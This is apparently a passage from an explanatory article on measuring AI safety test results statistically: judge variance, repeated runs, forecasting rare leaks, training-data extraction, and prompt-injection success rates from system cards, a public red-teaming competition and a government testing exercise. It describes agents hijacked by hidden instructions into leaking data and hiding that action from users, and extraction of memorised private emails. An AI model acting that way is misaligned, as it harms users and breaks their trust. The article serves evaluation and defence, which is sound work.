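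In a safety test, Messing had three judges label 141 replies from four commercial models. Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the score's variance, and disagreements about particular replies for another 16.7%. The replies were fixed, so these figures don't measure how much the score would change with the user's wording or a second run.

### Dividing a fixed budget

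If new wordings take no extra effort, the most precise design in the table is 100 wordings with one run each, which has a standard error of 4.6 points. But with only one run per wording, we can't tell how much of the variation comes from the wording. Running 50 wordings twice each makes it possible to estimate this and raises the standard error only to 5.0 points.

In practice, someone has to write each wording and check that it still asks for the same thing. If a new wording costs c times as much as a run, the best number of runs per wording is

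R = √(c × σ²_run / σ²_wording)

When adding a wording uses as much of the budget as 20 runs, this gives √(20 × 0.17 / 0.04), or about nine runs of each wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a related rule for dividing a budget of judge calls between new items and repeated calls.

Messing compared ways of using a testing budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out. Four wordings of the instructions gave similar scores, and all the wording terms together made up only 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran out of space before giving an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the wording share to 70%. The wording share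 therefore depends heavily on which prompts a tester accepts as versions of the same request.

Extra judges can be a better use of money than repeated labels. For the safety test, Messing calculated that using three judges, each with three versions of the instructions, would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one version, at nine times the cost. Using five versions and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. A tester can also rotate the judges instead of picking one at random. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that rotation reduced the variance of scores on a test of conversation quality by about 27 to 40% with the same number of judge calls.

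### Replies that share a request

Repeated runs and paraphrases of one request aren't independent evidence about requests in general, and a tester who treats them as independent will get a margin of error that is too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test was about three times larger after accounting for the fact that several questions shared the same passage.

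Heverin's figures allow a similar calculation. Treating GPT-4o's 1,625 replies as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.0437 × 0.9563 / 1,625) = 0.5 percentage points

But the replies came from 65 requests, and all the escapes came from 18 of those requests. The spread between requests is smallest if those 18 had equal numbers of escapes. Even then, the standard error calculated from the 65 request averages would be 0.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 2.7% to 6.1% instead of 3.4% to 5.4%. The 1,625 replies therefore estimate the overall escape rate no more precisely than about 550 independent replies would.

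Testers often calculate such intervals by resampling their data many times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, so the interval reflects the number of questions rather than the number of replies.

### Comparing two wordings across many requests

To find out whether asking for 2,000 words generally causes more leaks, a tester should put both versions of the request to the same set of memos. Some memos will leak easily at either length, and comparing the two versions memo by memo removes much of that variation. Miller's formula for comparing two models on the same questions works equally well for two wordings:

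n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A / K + σ²_B / K) / δ²

Here, n is the number of memos, K the number of runs of each version, and δ the average difference the tester wants to detect. The σ² terms are the run-to-run variances of the two versions, and ω² measures how much the true difference varies from memo to memo.

In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to about 7.5. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6, because the ω² term remains.

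Pairing and repetition work best together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions. The smallest difference that a typical unpaired comparison of two models can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to about 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that once models are paired, randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. Repeats are therefore especially useful when a tester can't add more memos.

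### What single-shot tests do well

Few methods estimate an average disclosure rate over many prompts better than running each prompt once. The expected result of one run is that prompt's disclosure rate, so the average over all the runs is an unbiased estimate of the average rate, even if every prompt sometimes leads to disclosure and sometimes to refusal.

When prompts differ in how often they leak, testing many prompts once each estimates the average leak rate more precisely than spending the same number of runs on repeats of fewer prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts leak in half of their runs and the rest never leak, for an average of 5%. With 1,000 runs, testing 1,000 prompts once gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, while testing 100 prompts ten times gives 1.6. Wang points out that the spread of single-run results already includes the variation both between questions and between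 runs, so the tester doesn't need repeats to calculate the margin of error.

Individual flips often cancel out in such an average. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed when the researchers repeated a test at temperature 0. The changes went in both directions. Across four to eight repeats, one of the study's main safety measures moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

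The average applies only to prompts like those in the test and to the temperature the tester used. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. Suppose the model answers each question in one token, and its chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also change the average, as in the password scene that GPT-4 failed at temperature 0 but usually passed at temperature 1.

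### What single-shot tests miss

Because a failure rate is an average, 50 leaks from 1,000 prompts run once each could come from 50 prompts that always leak or from 1,000 that each leak in 5% of runs. A developer might fix 50 prompts one by one, but if all 1,000 leak occasionally, a user can get the information by repeating any of them enough times.

Running every prompt a second time would distinguish 50 prompts that always leak, all of which would leak both times, from a set in which every prompt leaks in 5% of runs, where only about two or three would. Two runs per prompt are still too few to identify most of the fragile prompts, since a prompt that leaks in 10% of runs will leak in neither run 81% of the time.

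A single-shot test can also miss failures that are rare on every prompt. If 10,000 users each send a different prompt and each prompt leaks in 0.01% of runs, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A single-shot test of 1,000 such prompts would find no leak about 90% of the time.

### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one run produces the unwanted behaviour. For a leak, this is the disclosure rate q. They then forecast three quantities for a larger number of prompts:

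- the highest rate of any prompt
- the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, such as 50%
- the chance of at least one failure when each prompt runs once, which is 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₙ)

All three depend largely on the few most dangerous prompts, and a small test may miss prompts as dangerous as those users will eventually send. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the highest rates in the test. They assume that if the highest rate is written as 10^(−s), s shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

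For example, suppose the highest rate is 10^(−4) among 100 wordings of the memo request and 10^(−3) among 1,000. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast of 10^(−2.25), or about 0.6%, for 10,000 wordings and 10^(−1.69), or about 2%, for 100,000. The actual method fits a line to the ten highest rates in the test.

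They tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest rate among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the highest rate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

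Most of these experiments calculated the probability of one harmful sentence, which doesn't require generating any replies. This method misses replies that give the same information in different words. In a smaller check, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. Their predictions of whether the highest keyword rate would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

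The forecasts depend on ten prompts, so an unusual one can distort them. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, but users may change their wording after a refusal. Estimating very low rates by sampling also requires many runs. Testing each of a thousand wordings a thousand times would take a million runs, although Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the total by stopping early on wordings that are unlikely to be among the worst.

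### Extracting text from training data

Some protected information comes from a model's training data rather than its prompt, such as a private email or a copyrighted passage. Researchers commonly test for this by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the next part exactly at temperature 0. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. They call a passage (n, p)-extractable if n runs have at least a probability p of reproducing it at least once. If q is the chance of reproducing it in one run, this requires

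1 − (1 − q)^n ≥ p, or n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

In one example, the test at temperature 0 failed because the model ranked a single token of the real text second most likely. After that token, its output drifted further from the original. With ordinary sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of reproducing all 50 tokens, so a user would need four runs for an even chance of obtaining the passage and 17 for a 95% chance.

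A tester with access to the model's probabilities can calculate q from one pass instead of running the model repeatedly. The pass gives the probability of each token in the passage, and q is the product of these probabilities.

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 examples from the Enron emails in the training data of the open Pythia models. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the test at temperature 0 extracted 1.3% of the examples, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%, nearly seven times as much. The extra matches were probably memorised rather than lucky guesses, because the model almost never reproduced similar emails that were not in its training data. With a required probability of 90%, 500,000 attempts extracted 4.4% of the training examples and 0.3% of the unseen ones.

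The single test can also overstate the risk when users have few attempts. If a passage counts as extracted only when the chance of success is at least 50%, users need more than 17 attempts per passage before the extraction rate matches the 1.3% found at temperature 0. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B at temperature 0, but a lower one under repeated sampling, whatever the number of attempts. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition of extraction to models that don't generate text strictly from left to right.

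The shortcut for calculating q works only when the tester knows the exact text that would count as a leak. The model could reveal the Leeds closing date in many ways, so for a secret like this the tester still has to sample replies and check each one.

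## How developers, outside testers and governments count attempts

Developers publish many of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. The most detailed counts of repeated attempts in these cards are for prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. These attacks use hidden instructions to try to make an AI agent do something harmful, such as send out private data, delete files or spend money. Because only some of the attacks seek private data, the results are only partial evidence about disclosure. They also cover deliberate attacks rather than ordinary requests.

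### One, ten and a hundred attempts

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is an old model by now, but its results illustrate how much the number of attempts matters. The security firm Gray Swan tested it with attacks that The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* calls "very strong". The last column shows what would happen if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success:

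| Attempts | Measured success rate | With a 4.7% chance on every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A developer could truthfully publish either 4.7%, this model's attack success rate for one attempt, or 63%, its rate for 100 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would be about 99%. The measured rate is far lower, probably because some targets were much harder to attack than others, as in CAISI's 25-attempt experiment.

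Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with 10 and 1.0% with 15. For Opus 5, the rates were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. For the strongest model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rate was 9.2% with 15 attempts.

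Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate is based on five successes in 7,124 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.16%. In 23% of the runs, a safety classifier passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded once in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four times in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered. One success is too few to establish Anthropic's conclusion that the switch does not weaken protection, since it is compatible with a rate more than four times Fable 5.1's. Results for the older Fable 5 are better evidence, with success rates of 1.13% after a switch and 1.43% without one.

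According to VentureBeat, the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 did not give success rates over repeated attempts. Both companies have since released newer models, so this describes their reporting in early 2026. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 reported that, without safeguards, attacks on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. A customer who compared that 78.6% with another company's single-attempt rate would penalise Anthropic for testing more thoroughly.

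### Attempts and scenarios

The Fable 5.1 card also describes a harder coding test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, called Shade, on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models. It then ran the attacker 200 times on each of the same scenarios with the newer models. Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results with reasoning turned on and without the additional safeguards against prompt injection:

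| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 is about three and a half times as vulnerable as Opus 5 when measured by attempts, but only slightly more vulnerable when measured by scenarios. The per-attempt figure matters more to a company whose attackers will get one or two tries, and the per-scenario figure matters more to a company whose attackers can keep trying.

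The choice of attacks matters even more. In the coding scenarios of the other Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time, even with 15 attempts. But Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

Chance can also affect such tables. With reasoning off, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.15% of attempts without the additional safeguards and 0.20% with them. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Out of 8,000 attempts, that is about 12 and 16 successes, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

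For refusals, Anthropic repeats each prompt but publishes only an average. It gave its coding agent, Claude Code, 61 malicious requests, ran each ten times, and found that Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of runs. The description of this test doesn't specify a judge or a temperature. The average doesn't show whether the roughly 59 runs without a refusal came from as few as six requests or as many as 59. Publishing the number of requests with at least one failure, as in the Shade test, would distinguish these cases without more runs.

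A refusal rate also leaves out what the model reveals while refusing. In one of Anthropic's election tests, Mythos 5.1 repeatedly refused to write a list of supporters with invented identities but described how someone could make one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious agent requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped most often with legitimate security tasks. A higher threshold for refusing would produce both results, so the lower refusal rate does not necessarily mean that the model has become worse at recognising malicious requests.

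### A public competition with 13 models

Researchers from Gray Swan, several AI developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute analysed a public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that every model failed at least once.

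Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37.

Dziemian and colleagues calculated the 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 by dividing successes by all attempts, after removing exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario. The figure is therefore an average over thousands of different wordings, including many poor ones, rather than the chance that a particular prompt will work.

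After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks. Those that had worked on Claude and GPT models succeeded again on the same model at least half the time. Suppose 120 of 12,000 wordings work half the time and the rest never work. One run of each wording will produce about 60 successes, or 0.5%, and about half of those will succeed again in a second run. If every wording had a 0.5% chance instead, rerunning the 60 would probably produce no successes.

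The reruns also provide direct evidence of run-to-run variation, since some attacks failed the second time with the same wording.

A model's attack success rate also depends on which attacks testers include. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% across all competition attempts, 2.5% across the 2,679 attacks that had already worked on some model, and 4.7% in Gray Swan's separate benchmark of very strong attacks. These tests may also have used different settings.

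Participants' habits also affected the rates. They chose which models and scenarios to attack, and an attempt counted as a success only if they submitted it for judging, which they did for about a quarter of their attempts. Someone who tried many half-formed ideas would lower a model's rate without making the model any safer. Dziemian and colleagues found that most models faced a similar number of attackers and that the ranking stayed largely stable, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

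For most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a judge model scored the reply. An agent that sent out private data and then told the user about it would therefore count as having resisted the attack.

This rule made a large difference for Opus 4.5. Only 23.7% of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second, so the agent took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, about four times the headline rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the action rate was about 16%, twice the headline rate. The action rate is more relevant to a company worried about confidentiality, because telling the user about a leak doesn't undo it.

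### A joint exercise by government institutes

Government bodies have also tested leaks that happen without an attacker. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), institutes from eight countries and the European Commission gave agents tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. In one type of task, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

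The institutes compared human labels of the results with the verdicts of two judge models. Depending on the language, one judge's verdicts differed from the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other's on 23% to 41%. The judges' verdicts were usually more lenient. In one case, a judge detected that the agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the result an outright refusal.

Agents passed about 35% of the leakage tasks. An agent could fail by leaking information, refusing a harmless task or being unable to operate its tools, so the disclosure rate can't be calculated from these results.

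The main results come from a single run for each model and language. The better model's average pass rate was 46%. In a single run of 156 tasks, a rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Seah and colleagues saw agents comply with some tasks and refuse similar ones for no clear reason. They suggest that randomness may be responsible, but testing this would take more than one run per task.

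South Korea's institute tested one model five times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no significant difference in average pass rates. As with Broadwater's results, the average can stay steady even when individual tasks switch between passing and failing.

A separate part of the exercise tested two models on hacking puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten runs per puzzle at a standard temperature of 0.7. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five runs but changed little over the next five. Yet on the easier benchmark, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of 79 puzzles, and the other on 39.

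Five runs may therefore be enough to estimate an average, but if a prompt leaks in 10% of runs, five runs will miss the leak 59% of the time and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time. For tasks where one success is enough, the institutes suggest that future exercises report success within a given number of attempts.

The institutes also found that changing the agent's instructions, such as telling it to reason step by step, did not significantly change how many puzzles it solved. That result concerns ability, so it doesn't show whether rewording a confidentiality instruction affects what a model discloses.

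The joint exercise and CAISI's account of the competition offer methods and advice, but neither sets a minimum number of runs or wordings. CAISI stresses that security tests must keep changing because attackers adapt to each model and its defences.

### Cost, rate limits and changing models

Repeated sampling can take a lot of work, especially when people check the results. The joint exercise tested two models on 156 tasks in nine languages, which produced 2,808 results to label. Running everything five times would have produced 14,040. To reduce the work, testers can run a random subset of tasks a second time to see how often outcomes change. Software can search every reply for an exact password, and people can then check a sample of the replies without a match.

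Limits on how many requests a customer may send can also slow a test. At 50 requests an hour, the 860 runs needed to tell a disclosure rate of 5% from one of 10% would take about 17 hours. If the tester splits the runs over two days, with all the 200-word requests on the first and all the 2,000-word requests on the second, a change to the service overnight could look like an effect of length. Sending the two versions in random order prevents this.

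A more serious objection is that results go out of date quickly. Anthropic published the card for Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and by 11 November *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was reviewing the card for the company's next release. The tests also change. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results from the Gray Swan benchmark and dropped some older models. Gray Swan also discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used reasoning because a default setting had changed.

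Comparing figures from different system cards can be misleading. In coding tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in none of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6. In VentureBeat's account of a later card, attacks in such tests succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. The models may have become more vulnerable, but the attacks may also have become stronger. A tester can separate these explanations by keeping the old prompts and running the same test on the old and new models, as long as the older model is still available.

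Anthropic notes about its own tests that repeated attempts make detection more likely, and some critics may also object that no real attacker gets 200 tries. But the attempts needn't all target the same person. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Even if each agent that reads it has only a 0.1% chance of obeying, at least one probably will. The same arithmetic applies to a thousand employees who each ask once about the Leeds memo, even if none is trying to extract a secret.
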